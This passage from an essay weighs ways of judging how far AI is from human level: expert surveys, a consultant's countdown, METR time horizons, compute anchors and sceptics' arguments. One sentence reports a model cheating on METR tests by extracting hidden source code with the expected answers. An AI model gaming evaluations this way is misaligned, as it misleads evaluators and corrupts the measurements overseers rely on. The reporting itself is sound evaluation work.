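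Researchers who judged machine learning as a whole implied an earlier date for reaching human level than those who judged a part of it. This is odd, because if the whole field reaches human level, its parts should have got there too. Robin Hanson gives an explanation that fits in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, from 2019. He says people rely on simple theories and overlook messy details when they think about something broad and distant, but notice everything that could go wrong when they think about something specific. For example, people say "sure" when asked whether they will have a happy marriage, but start listing problems when asked whether their current relationship will survive next week. Hanson therefore trusts people who have worked on the same problems for 20 years more than people who give a date for AI in general.

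The survey also asked directly for the year by which human-level AI would have a 50% chance of existing. The median answer was 2056, the same year that the 36 figure implies. The match is only weak confirmation, because the survey got other answers when it asked the question differently. The 36 figure also depends on who replied. Most of the 107 who did had been in their area for less than 10 years, and a sample with more veterans would have given a later date.

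### If the pace doubles

Progress may also speed up. Suppose a field has covered 10% of the distance in 20 years, and its pace doubles every ten years. The first decade then contributed 3.3% and the second 6.7%, and the next three would contribute 13.3%, 26.7% and 53.3%. These add up to 103%, so the field would cover the remaining 90% in just under 30 years, instead of the 180 it would take at a constant pace.

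If the pace rises smoothly and doubles every *d* years, the time left is:

*d* × log₂(1 + (2^(*t*/*d*) − 1) / *f*) − *t*

With *t* = 20, *d* = 10 and *f* = 0.1, this is 10 × log₂(31) − 20, or 29.5 years. The table applies both formulas to the range of answers Hanson received.

| Covered in 20 years | Years left at a constant pace | Years left if the pace doubles every ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 20 |
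| 10% | 180 | 30 |
| 5% | 380 | 39 |
| 1% | 1,980 | 62 |

The longest estimate is 25 times the shortest at a constant pace, but only three times the shortest with doubling. The experts' answers about distance therefore matter much less than our assumptions about speed. With doubling, a field that has covered 10% of the distance would be 40% of the way there in time, since 20 of the 50 years would be over.

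Doubling every ten years is an invented figure, and the experts Hanson asked in 2012 would have rejected it. It would mean that two thirds of the progress they had seen came in the second decade, but Mitchell and Shanahan, who had watched their fields for the full 20 years, saw no noticeable acceleration. Of the nine experts who commented on the pace, three called it steady, two thought it was slowing and four thought it was speeding up. But all four answered in 2014 or later, and three of them said the acceleration had started within the last five years. The pace seems to have changed while Hanson was asking, though we can't determine by how much from the experts' impressions. Measured growth rates would be a better basis than a guess about doubling.

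### What happened to language

We can check the method on language processing. Cardie said in 2013 that her field had come 20% of the way in 20 years, or about one percentage point a year. At that pace, it would have been 32% of the way there in 2025.

In 2014 Peter Norvig, then at Google, agreed with her. He told Hanson that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable in 20 years, but that "deeper question answering" still had far to go. By 2023, LLMs had reached the 2016 survey's milestones for translation and school essays, and in 2025 GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing on the Hendrycks test. That test doesn't cover everything Cardie's field was trying to do in 1993, and LLMs still make things up. But for the 32% to be right, two thirds of the field's work would still have to be undone, and it is hard to think what that would be.

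Doubling the pace every decade wouldn't have been enough either. Starting from Cardie's 20%, it gives 55% in 2025.

The failure has two possible causes, and we can't fully separate them. Cardie may have been right about the distance and the field then sped up enormously, or the distance may have been shorter than anyone thought. Researchers in 2013 expected to solve parsing, translation, summarising and question answering more or less separately, but training one large network to predict text improved all of them. Even someone who understood each problem perfectly would have overestimated the distance if they didn't foresee that one method would help with them all.

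Hanson had allowed for this in the 2019 interview. He said that past experience is a good guide as long as the field stays in a similar regime, with similar problems, tools, people and incentives. LLMs were arguably a new regime. This caveat protects the method from refutation but makes it much less useful, because we can't rely on it without knowing whether a new regime is coming, which is most of what we wanted to find out.

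Pessimism has held up better in Dollar's field. Google DeepMind reported in July 2026 that a humanoid robot running its newest robotics model could screw in a light bulb in 36% of attempts and seal a ziplock bag in 40%. Most people can do both, but these results still look like more than the half a percentage point of progress that Dollar's answer would allow for in those 12 years.

### Many small pieces

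Hanson has another reason for expecting a long wait, which doesn't depend on his survey. He thinks innovation consists mostly of many small improvements. The speed of the best locomotive, for example, rose fairly smoothly from about 1800, with a few modest jumps. In every academic field he has looked at, the most-cited papers account for a fairly small share of all citations. He expects intelligence to be similar, since he thinks brains are smart mainly because they contain many tools, each good at a limited range of things.

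Progress is more predictable when it comes in small pieces. If human-level AI depended on a single discovery that took 200 years on average, it could come at any time, with a chance of about one in 200 each year. If it depends on thousands of small discoveries, those that come early and those that come late largely cancel out, and the total will take perhaps 10% more or less time than expected. We could then be confident that a field that is only halfway after many decades won't finish in the next five years.

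This is a good argument against a sudden leap from far behind, but it doesn't imply a constant pace, because small pieces can arrive faster and faster. A wall of 100,000 bricks takes a century to build at 1,000 bricks a year, but a decade at 10,000. More researchers, more computing power and AI systems that write code could all speed up progress without any single advance being large.

The evidence from LLMs is mixed. Thousands of engineering improvements went into them, as Hanson would expect. But he also expected most of the value to come from specific tools, and a single general method has replaced many of the specialised programs for handling language. Hanson said in 2019 that examples of large innovations that greatly improved a system's performance could change his mind, and the transformer is an obvious candidate.

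Bergal (2019), one of Hanson's interviewers, noted that his estimate of a century or more was much longer than the 50 years AI researchers typically gave. Later, when GPT-3 and DALL-E were still news, Hanson put his median estimate at roughly 2150 in *When will computers be smarter than humans?* and was "pretty sure" it wouldn't happen within 30 years. This time his reason was economic. The world pays far more for human workers than for machines, and far more for machines than for AI, and AI's share had been rising very slowly. That share is still small, but it is no longer rising very slowly. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reports that Anthropic's revenue was growing at an annualised rate of 8,400%.

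He also had a personal reason for caution. In 1983, as a physics student, he read about some dramatic AI demonstrations, decided that human-level AI must be close, and left for Silicon Valley. He says that similar demonstrations have appeared in every decade since 1950 and that each time many people drew the same conclusion.

Recent forecasters have instead mostly underestimated AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with the following 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. So expertise did help, but 18 months is a short test for a method that produces dates in the 2090s.

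Experts can also change their minds within months. According to 80,000 Hours, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" two months later. If Hanson had asked him for a percentage both times, he might have given different answers.

### Ninety-eight per cent

Alan D. Thompson, an AI consultant and former chair of a Mensa committee on gifted families, keeps his own running estimate of progress toward AGI, with a dated list of reasons. *Alan’s conservative countdown to AGI* (Thompson, 2026) had reached 98% by the end of July.

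| Date | Value | Thompson's reason |
|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | 20% | The transformer |
| November 2020 | 30% | GPT-3 |
| May 2022 | 39% | Gato, a DeepMind program that could chat, play Atari games and stack blocks |
| March 2023 | 48% | GPT-4 |
| December 2023 | 61% | Google's Gemini Ultra scored 90% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam |
| September 2024 | 81% | OpenAI's o1 solved all of Thompson's own test prompts |
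| December 2024 | 88% | OpenAI's o3 |
| November 2025 | 96% | A DeepMind network design for continual learning |
| July 2026 | 98% | Gemini Robotics 2, which controls a whole humanoid robot |

The list is more open than Chen's 80%, since anyone can look up the reason for each increase and disagree with it. But Thompson doesn't publish a set of parts with weights, so readers can't calculate the total themselves or work out why GPT-4 was worth six points and OpenAI's video generator Sora four.

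Thompson set three milestones in advance. An AI should be helpful, honest and harmless at around 50%, have a physical body controlled by an LLM at around 60%, and pass the coffee test at around 80%. In March 2023 he wrote that his countdown couldn't reach 60% without a body. Nine months later he moved it past 60% because of Gemini Ultra's score on an exam, which doesn't require a body. He then moved it past 80% because o1 solved written prompts. That same month, he listed a video of a robot making coffee in an unfamiliar house, but he didn't raise the percentage for it.

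The size of an increase is hard to predict, even for very similar events. In July 2024, DeepMind's systems reached silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the countdown went up by one point. A year later, systems from OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal level, and the countdown didn't change. If AGI shouldn't have to solve Olympiad problems because the average person can't, that would justify adding nothing for gold, but it would also rule out the point for silver.

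The definition of the endpoint also changes. Thompson first defines AGI as a machine at the level of the median human. On the same page, he gives a much stricter definition, which requires the machine to have a body and be at least as good as "any human, in practically every field".

In October 2025, Thompson put AI at 95%, while Hendrycks and colleagues put GPT-5 at 58% in the first version of their paper. Thompson objected that they measured AI against an expert rather than an average person and that they left out physical abilities. The difference in standard could explain why his number is higher. But counting physical abilities should make it lower, because robots were much worse at physical work than LLMs were at written work. Adding housework to the Hendrycks test, for example, would have lowered GPT-5's score.

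In 2023, readers of the countdown used GPT-4 and curve fitting to predict when it would reach 100%, and got January 2025, July 2025, July 2026 and October 2026. The first three dates passed with the countdown still below 100%. It had risen by 27 points in the year to December 2024, but took another 19 months to rise by ten. This could mean that the last abilities are the hardest, or that someone who has already awarded 88 points has to award the remaining 12 sparingly.

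Nobody else grades the countdown, it has no margin of error, and none of its entries lowers the total. Many of the entries rely on companies' announcements and videos of their own robots. Such a list is also biased toward successes, because companies announce what their systems have just learned to do and rarely the problems that remain unsolved. The veterans in Hanson's survey worked on unsolved problems every day, which may be why they gave such low numbers, and also why they didn't foresee that one method would solve so many of those problems.

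Thompson does mention some of what is missing. In his note on the rise to 98%, he reports that the robot has a 36% success rate with light bulbs and can't yet be relied on to assemble IKEA furniture.

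## Can the remaining distance be read off a trend?

A trend line looks more objective than an expert's impression or a consultant's countdown because other people can check the measurements behind it. The best-known one in AI comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, and shows that models can do longer and longer tasks. People might try to estimate the remaining distance by extending the line to some point called human level and measuring how much of it is left.

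### Sixteen hours of work

A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. METR timed experts on software and research tasks that take people between one second and 16 hours. It then ran each model about eight times on each task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and fitted a curve to the results. The curve gives the model's chance of success at any task length *t*:

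1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Task length is the time a person would need, and the model may finish much sooner. Suppose *h* is 16 hours and *β* is 1. The model then completes 94% of one-hour tasks and 80% of four-hour tasks, but it is 99% reliable only on tasks under ten minutes.

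GPT-4, from March 2023, had a 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes on the larger set of tasks that METR (2026) introduced in January. In the spring, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a 50% horizon of "at least 16 hours". In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam put the model's 80% horizon at about four hours.

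METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable on that set of tasks, because too few of the tasks are long enough. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, adds that METR often had to guess how long people would take on the longest tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes David Rein of METR, who wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

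Cheating makes the measurement even harder. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts.

In November, METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

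### Ten per cent or seventy-one

Suppose we measure from GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes to a month of full-time work, about 167 hours. A horizon of 16 hours is then about 10% of the way in hours (16/167 = 0.096).

We can also count doublings. Starting from 3.5 minutes, it takes 8.1 doublings to reach 16 hours and 11.5 to reach 167 hours. By this count, the same model is 71% of the way there.

The two percentages give very different forecasts. GPT-4 came out about three years before METR tested Mythos Preview. If we put 10% into the constant-pace formula that Hanson used, which assumes that the horizon grows by the same number of hours every year, the remaining distance takes another 28 years. If the horizon instead keeps doubling at its average rate over those three years, the remaining distance takes 15 months.

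Doublings are the better guide to the date, because the horizon has grown roughly exponentially since 2019. But the 71% depends on the starting point, and there is no natural one, because a horizon can be halved forever without reaching zero. The figure also isn't a share of the research or of human abilities. Lee gives GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, a horizon of about 30 seconds, and starting there would make the figure 76%.

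The inputs are uncertain too. The 16 hours is a lower bound, so both percentages could be higher. In March, METR (2026) reported fixing a modelling mistake. GPT-4's 3.5 minutes dates from before that report, and the 16 hours from after it. The fix cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier models. Even a 20% cut to GPT-4's figure would change the 71% by less than a percentage point.

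The choice of endpoint matters far more, as the table shows for a 16-hour horizon.

| Endpoint | Share in hours | Share in doublings | Doublings left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A week (40 hours) | 40% | 86% | 1.3 |
| A month (167 hours) | 10% | 71% | 3.4 |
| A year (2,004 hours) | 0.8% | 54% | 7.0 |
| Three years (6,012 hours) | 0.3% | 49% | 8.6 |

The AI Futures forecasters originally required a horizon of three years for an automated coder, the first of their milestones, and later lowered this to one year. With the figures in the table, that change triples the share in hours and raises the share in doublings from 49% to 54%. It also removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months if the horizon doubles every four months. The forecasters may have had good reasons to think that one year was enough, but the change shortens the remaining distance without requiring any model to improve.

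Requiring more reliability moves the endpoint further away. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is four hours, which is 5.4 doublings short of a month. Its 50% horizon is two doublings closer.

Doublings aren't equally hard, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If we count doublings only from 30 minutes, 16 hours is 60% of the way to a month.

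The human times behind the chart are another source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds that a systematic error in these times could plausibly make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. The share in doublings could then be anywhere from 64% to 79%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the slope of the line is much more certain than its height.

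### Tidy tasks

A model that can do month-long software tasks may still be far from human-level AI. In 2025 many people took METR's study as confirmation that AGI was coming within five years. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* objected that the study provided little information about AGI.

The tasks are tidier than most real work. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists differences that METR acknowledges. For example, a computer can score every task, few tasks penalize mistakes, and none requires working with other agents. He also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people, and concludes that the chart is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. The sampling problem would mainly affect the height of the line. It would affect the slope only if the people who did the harder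 tasks were also more skilled, which ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out without more data from METR.

Horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other areas, including self-driving and computer use, and found horizons ranging from seconds to hours. A person who can do a day's programming can usually also fill in an online form, but we can't assume the same of an AI.

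Naam compares the chart with data OpenAI and Google have published on how often their models succeed at tasks their own staff give them. At 80% success, he estimates the horizon at about nine minutes for Google's models and 16 for OpenAI's, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests. Estimates based on METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

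Part of this gap exists because METR timed skilled programmers who were new to the problem, and someone who already knows the code can be up to ten times as fast. That would still leave a factor of three or four unexplained. But even a factor of 33 is only five doublings. At one doubling every four months, that would delay the forecast by 20 months without overturning it.

Naam's claim about speed is more damaging. He finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the chart predicts. If that continues, the gap will keep widening. But the period is short, and employees choose which tasks to give the models. If they give better models harder tasks of the same length, the horizon will grow more slowly than the models' abilities.

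METR's November update also suggests that the trend doesn't apply equally to all work. Some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

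### Computing power as a ruler

Before anyone had measured time horizons, forecasters tried to measure the distance in computing power. In a 2020 report on "biological anchors", Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, used biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy. If a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, it has performed about 10²⁴ by the time a person is in their early thirties. Repeating the computation done by every animal with a nervous system over the course of evolution would take about 10⁴¹ operations.

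Most of her estimates lay between these two. In them, she assumed a neural network that does roughly as much computation per second as a brain, and calculated how much training it would need. She gave each estimate a probability and combined them with forecasts of chip prices, spending and better algorithms. She arrived at an even chance of transformative AI by about 2050, and two years later moved that date to about 2040.

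The remaining distance depends greatly on the anchor. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, and outside estimates for GPT-4 are around 2 × 10²⁵. GPT-4 therefore went well past the raw figure for a human lifetime without becoming as capable as a person in their thirties. Yet it covered only about 10% of the distance from GPT-3 to the evolution figure, counted in factors of ten. Cotra gave little weight to either extreme, so GPT-4 didn't refute her report. It did show that matching a lifetime's computation isn't enough with current methods.

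Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, added a second point to the scale in 2023. He estimated how much more training computation it takes to go from AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that can do all of them. His best guess was 10,000 times as much, counting better algorithms as extra computation. He thought AI would probably cross this gap in about three years, because AI that does part of the research speeds up the rest.

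His best guess for the endpoint was 10³⁶ operations with the algorithms of 2020, which puts the 20% point at 10³². An AI at that point would have covered 20% of the distance from GPT-3 if we count in tasks, 68% if we count in factors of ten of operations, and 0.01% if we count in operations.

Evidence has since appeared for Davidson's feedback loop, in which partial automation speeds up research. METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026 and concluded that its models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of help from AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that they were confident the cause wasn't faster growth in training computation. This makes training computation alone a poor measure of the remaining distance. We still can't check Davidson's factor of 10,000, since people disagree about what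 it means for AI to do a task readily.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, had rejected this approach in his 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that the computation a mind needs depends on how it works, and that the first human-level AI would probably work differently from both a brain and the neural networks of the time. He pointed out that the brain also runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once we can supply a computer with 20 watts. He also noted that Moravec had already used the brain's computing power in 1988 to predict human-level machines by about 2010.

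One reply is that a new method would normally replace the old one only if it needed less computation. An estimate based on known methods can therefore be a rough upper limit, provided those methods would eventually work. Cotra also assumed in her report that algorithms would keep improving, though she couldn't foresee an entirely new one.

I think the reply supports forecasts of a date by which human-level AI should arrive, but not estimates of what percentage of the distance has been covered. If human-level AI will take at most 10³⁶ operations, we can estimate such a date, but a system at 10²⁷ could have covered almost any share of the distance.

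Yudkowsky's objection is weaker against time horizons, because they measure what models can do rather than what went into building them. Time horizons kept rising when developers moved from models that answer immediately to "reasoning" models. But both kinds of model are transformers, so we don't yet know whether the trend would continue through a larger change.

### A speed without a destination

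The Epoch Capabilities Index draws on many benchmarks and covers more than software tasks. GPT-4 scored about 126 on it, GPT-5 scored 150 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167. The best score has lately risen by about 14 points a year.

The scale has no mark for human level. With the same trend of 14 points a year, Astra would have covered 84% of the distance from GPT-4 to human level if human level were at 175, but 33% if it were at 250. Dividing Astra's score of 167 by 250 wouldn't give a useful measure of progress either, because the scale's zero is a convention, like zero degrees Celsius.

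Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon on METR's chart. At 14 points a year, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months, close to the recent pace on that chart. Benjamin Todd used Anthropic's internal version of the index to estimate that the best available models can do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. The conversion is useful when METR's tasks are too short to test a model, but it relies on a relationship found among weaker models. It also gives only a task length, so someone still has to decide which length counts as human level.

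Measuring the rate of progress is useful even if we don't know how much progress remains, because we can notice when the rate changes. METR found that Anthropic's models had gained points on the company's index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This result depends partly on which models are included. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves AI), notes that with only public models, the data could be read as a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change of pace. Including Anthropic's unreleased models makes that reading much harder to defend.

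It is less clear what caused the change. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't settle the question.

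Small differences in the trend now lead to very different forecasts. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Cotra, who now works at METR, says that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, expects AI to start improving itself explosively in 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Thezvi puts the chance of a fully automated AI researcher that year below 50%. All three have read the same report and disagree mostly about whether the acceleration will continue.

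### When to trust the line

A trend can forecast better than a list of missing parts when the parts have a common solution that nobody has identified, as in language processing before LLMs. A trend in overall results would have reflected the improvement without anyone having to foresee its cause.

Extrapolating a trend can also give a better prediction than a plausible argument for a sudden jump. In early 2025 there seemed to be good reason to expect very fast progress, because developers were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, says this could have meant a 50% horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of about three hours. There was no great leap, although the horizon's doubling time had shortened to around 135 days, from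 185 the year before.

The next year, progress was faster than the trend. In January 2026, Cotra calculated that the long-run doubling rate would give a horizon of just under 20 hours by December. Her own guess was 24 hours, in case progress had sped up. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and by March she thought her forecast was much too low. This error is still small compared with that of Hanson's method, which was off by decades for language.

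Extrapolation becomes much riskier when whatever drives the trend changes. Spending on computers can't keep growing several times faster than the economy, so progress could slow when money or electricity runs short. If AI does more of the research, progress could instead speed up. Extending a straight line on METR's chart leaves out both possibilities, although both could happen within a few years.

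A list of parts is better at exposing an ability that the trend doesn't measure. METR's software tasks are self-contained, and a model can do many of them without remembering anything from the day before. Its horizon could double several more times while its score for storing long-term memories stayed at zero. That might not matter for a job that comes with complete instructions, but an employee who spends a month on a project also has to learn how the company works and remember it for the next one.

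## Are large language models on a path to human-level AI at all?

Time horizons and test scores show how much LLMs have improved, but they can't show that LLMs would reach human level if they kept improving. The method behind LLMs may have a limit that further work can't remove. A monkey that climbs 20 metres up a tree while the Moon is overhead gets 20 metres closer to it, and we could express this as a percentage of the distance, but the monkey can't reach the Moon by climbing because no tree is tall enough.

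### The monkey and the Moon

The first-step fallacy is treating early success as evidence that the same line of work will reach the final goal. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel coined the term. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticised AI research from the 1960s onwards, explained the fallacy in 2012 using the monkey analogy, which came from his brother Stuart, an engineer. Hubert objected that AI researchers pictured a continuum with human-level AI at the far end, so that any improvement in a program counted as progress, "no matter how trivial".

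Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes this and applies it to later systems such as Watson, a quiz-playing computer that IBM described as "a first step into cognitive systems". Mitchell also discusses the perceptron, an early neural network that the US Navy demonstrated in 1958 and expected to walk, talk, write and be conscious of its existence. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that perceptrons could solve only very limited kinds of problems, and in the 1970s governments sharply cut AI funding.

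The perceptron is an awkward example, though, because LLMs descend from it. It did turn out to be a first step, at least towards machines that can talk and write. The Navy was right that it would lead to such machines but badly underestimated the remaining work, which took about 60 years and several more inventions.

As an argument against a particular AI method, the charge of a first-step fallacy goes roughly like this:

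1. The method has succeeded only at a limited range of tasks.
2. Human-level AI also needs common sense.
3. The method can't produce common sense, however far researchers develop it.
4. Therefore, the method won't lead to human-level AI, and succeeding with it brings human-level AI no closer.

LLMs cast the most doubt on the third premise. Mitchell uses "common sense" to mean the basic knowledge of space, time, causes, objects and other people that infants have, together with the ability to use it in new situations. In 2021 she wrote that no one yet knew how to give this to machines. Bar-Hillel had proposed a test case in 1960: the sentence "The box was in the pen", said of a child's toy box. A translator has to know that a toy box fits inside a playpen but not inside a writing pen, and Bar-Hillel argued that no imaginable program could work this out. LLMs now routinely handle such sentences,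 including new ones that can't have been in their training data.

But an LLM that has common sense about things it reads can lack it about things it sees. GPT-5 got nearly full marks for general knowledge on the Hendrycks test, which includes questions like the one about the dropped bottle. In Meta's IntPhys 2 benchmark, a model watches videos and judges whether the events in them are physically plausible. The best models of 2025 did only slightly better than chance, according to *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025).

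The fourth step of the argument is also too strong. A method that can't produce common sense by itself could still be part of a system that has it. Inventing the engine was progress towards cars, even though an engine can't steer.

Passing a test can also be evidence that LLMs can reach human level without proving it. Suppose we think there is a 20% chance that they can. They then pass a hard new test, which they had a 90% chance of passing if they can reach human level and a 45% chance if they can't. Our estimate should rise to 33%, which is 0.2 × 0.9 divided by (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.45). The monkey's climb wouldn't change our estimate of whether any tree reaches the Moon, because monkeys climb equally well either way. The strongest evidence therefore comes from LLMs passing tests that sceptics expected them to fail.

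Sceptics have often been wrong about a method's limits. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked Dreyfus for arguing that a computer-controlled arm couldn't be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. By 2024 Google DeepMind had a robot arm that could beat amateurs at the game.

### Aircraft and rockets

In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks gives a more detailed version of the monkey analogy. He compares the results of 20th-century AI research to balloons, kites and gliders, and deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, to powered aircraft. He expects deep learning to transform the world. But he compares achieving human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon, and thinks that a hundred years of improving aircraft wouldn't get anyone there. It would take rockets, which work on different principles.

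Brooks also thinks we know as little about what human-level AI requires as people two hundred years ago knew about what reaching the Moon requires. Nobody then could have worked out whether chemical rockets would be powerful enough, which depends on the strength of the Earth's gravity. If the Earth had the same density and twice the diameter, its surface gravity would be twice as strong, and today's chemical rockets probably couldn't put people into orbit.

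He admits that he looked for an analogy to fit beliefs he already held. The analogy explains his view clearly but isn't evidence for it, because people disagree about whether LLMs are more like aircraft or early rockets. It is also less discouraging than he intended, since people landed on the Moon only 66 years after the Wright brothers' first powered flight.

A reader commented under Brooks's post that there is little between the Earth and the Moon, whereas AI researchers keep finding useful fragments of minds along the way. The reader conceded that these fragments could encourage people to build longer ladders. Mitchell quotes Brooks making a similar point about computer chips. He said that because chips kept getting faster, researchers felt they were still making progress and may not have noticed that they were in a dead end.

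### What a child has seen

Yann LeCun is the most prominent researcher who thinks LLMs won't lead to human-level AI. He invented the convolutional neural network, which computers use to recognise images, and spent 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist. He then left to start a company, AMI, with a reported $1 billion in initial funding (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026). He accepts that LLMs are useful. But in September 2026 he told an audience in Paris that they weren't a viable path to human-like intelligence (Alliancy, *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine*, 2026).

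LeCun often makes the case with a calculation, which IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* sets out. An LLM trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. At three bytes each, that is 60 to 90 terabytes, which he rounds up to 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about two megabytes a second, for a total of 115 terabytes. The child has seen about as much data as an LLM is trained on. A person reading 12 hours a day would need about 400,000 years to read the LLM's training text, according to Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun*.

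The calculation measures how much data comes in, not how much anyone can learn from it. A child who stares at a blank wall for an hour receives 7.2 gigabytes and learns almost nothing. Children blind from birth receive none of this visual data and still develop human-level intelligence. LeCun could reply that blind children touch things, move around, and hear and feel the results of their actions. That is a better argument, but it concerns interaction with the world, not the amount of data. He also concludes only that training on text alone can't lead to human-level AI, and many of today's models train on images, sound and the results of their own actions as well.

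LeCun has a stronger argument about prediction. Text comes from a limited vocabulary, so an LLM can give every possible next token a probability. It can't do the same for video, because there is no list of every possible next frame. In a video of a car approaching a red light, the movements of the leaves behind it are unpredictable and don't matter, but a model that predicts every pixel has to predict them too. LeCun's alternative, the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), turns each part of a video into a compact internal description and learns to predict the description of a missing part instead of its pixels. It can therefore ignore the leaves and learn that the car will stop. He wants to use this method to build "world models", which predict how the surroundings will change and what an action would do.

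In October 2026, LeCun and Randall Balestriero claimed to show that a small model trained on good data represents the world better than an LLM 660 times its size. *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve* (Cadot, 2026) reports the study and the excitement about it on social media. If the result holds up, it suggests that LLMs are a very inefficient way to model the world, but it doesn't rule out a human-level system that combines an LLM with a world model.

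LLMs' success at mathematics is consistent with LeCun's argument about prediction. He agrees that they are excellent at mathematics and programming, because these involve predictable sequences, according to IT之家's *AI 教父”杨立昆：下一代 AI 须理解现实世界*. But their success counts against his claim, reported by Xataka, that LLMs have a gigantic memory and can retrieve what is in it, but don't invent new solutions. If referees accept even a few of the mathematical results that OpenAI released in October 2026, LeCun will have to explain how a system that only retrieves could produce proofs that nobody had written before.

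### Marcus's hybrids and six open problems

According to Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of deep learning, expects human-level AI to combine deep learning with something else. Marcus has long favoured adding symbolic methods, which apply explicit rules to explicit facts, as a calculator does. He also pointed out that charades was much harder for AI than Go, because charades takes acting, language and an understanding of what other people are thinking. DeepMind's researchers had called Go one of the most challenging domains, and Mitchell cites Marcus's comparison as an example of how people misjudge what is hard.

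It may be hard to tell whether Marcus is right. LLMs already write and run programs, and running a program is a symbolic method. If an LLM with enough symbolic tools reached human level, Marcus and the companies that build LLMs could both claim to have predicted it.

Other sceptics name specific research problems. One of them lists six and claims that LLMs have made no progress on any of them.

| Problem | Example |
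|---|---|
| Hierarchical planning | Making a sandwich includes getting bread, which includes walking to the kitchen, which includes stepping over the cat |
| Continual learning | A model stops learning when its training ends |
| Learning from video | Video has no natural units like words to predict |
| Data efficiency | AlphaStar, a program for the game StarCraft II, learned from 971,000 human games and then practised for the equivalent of 60,000 years |
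| Generalisation | MuZero can play 57 Atari games but couldn't play a 58th without more training |
| Reliability | Some jobs require being right 99.999% of the time, and 90% is useless |

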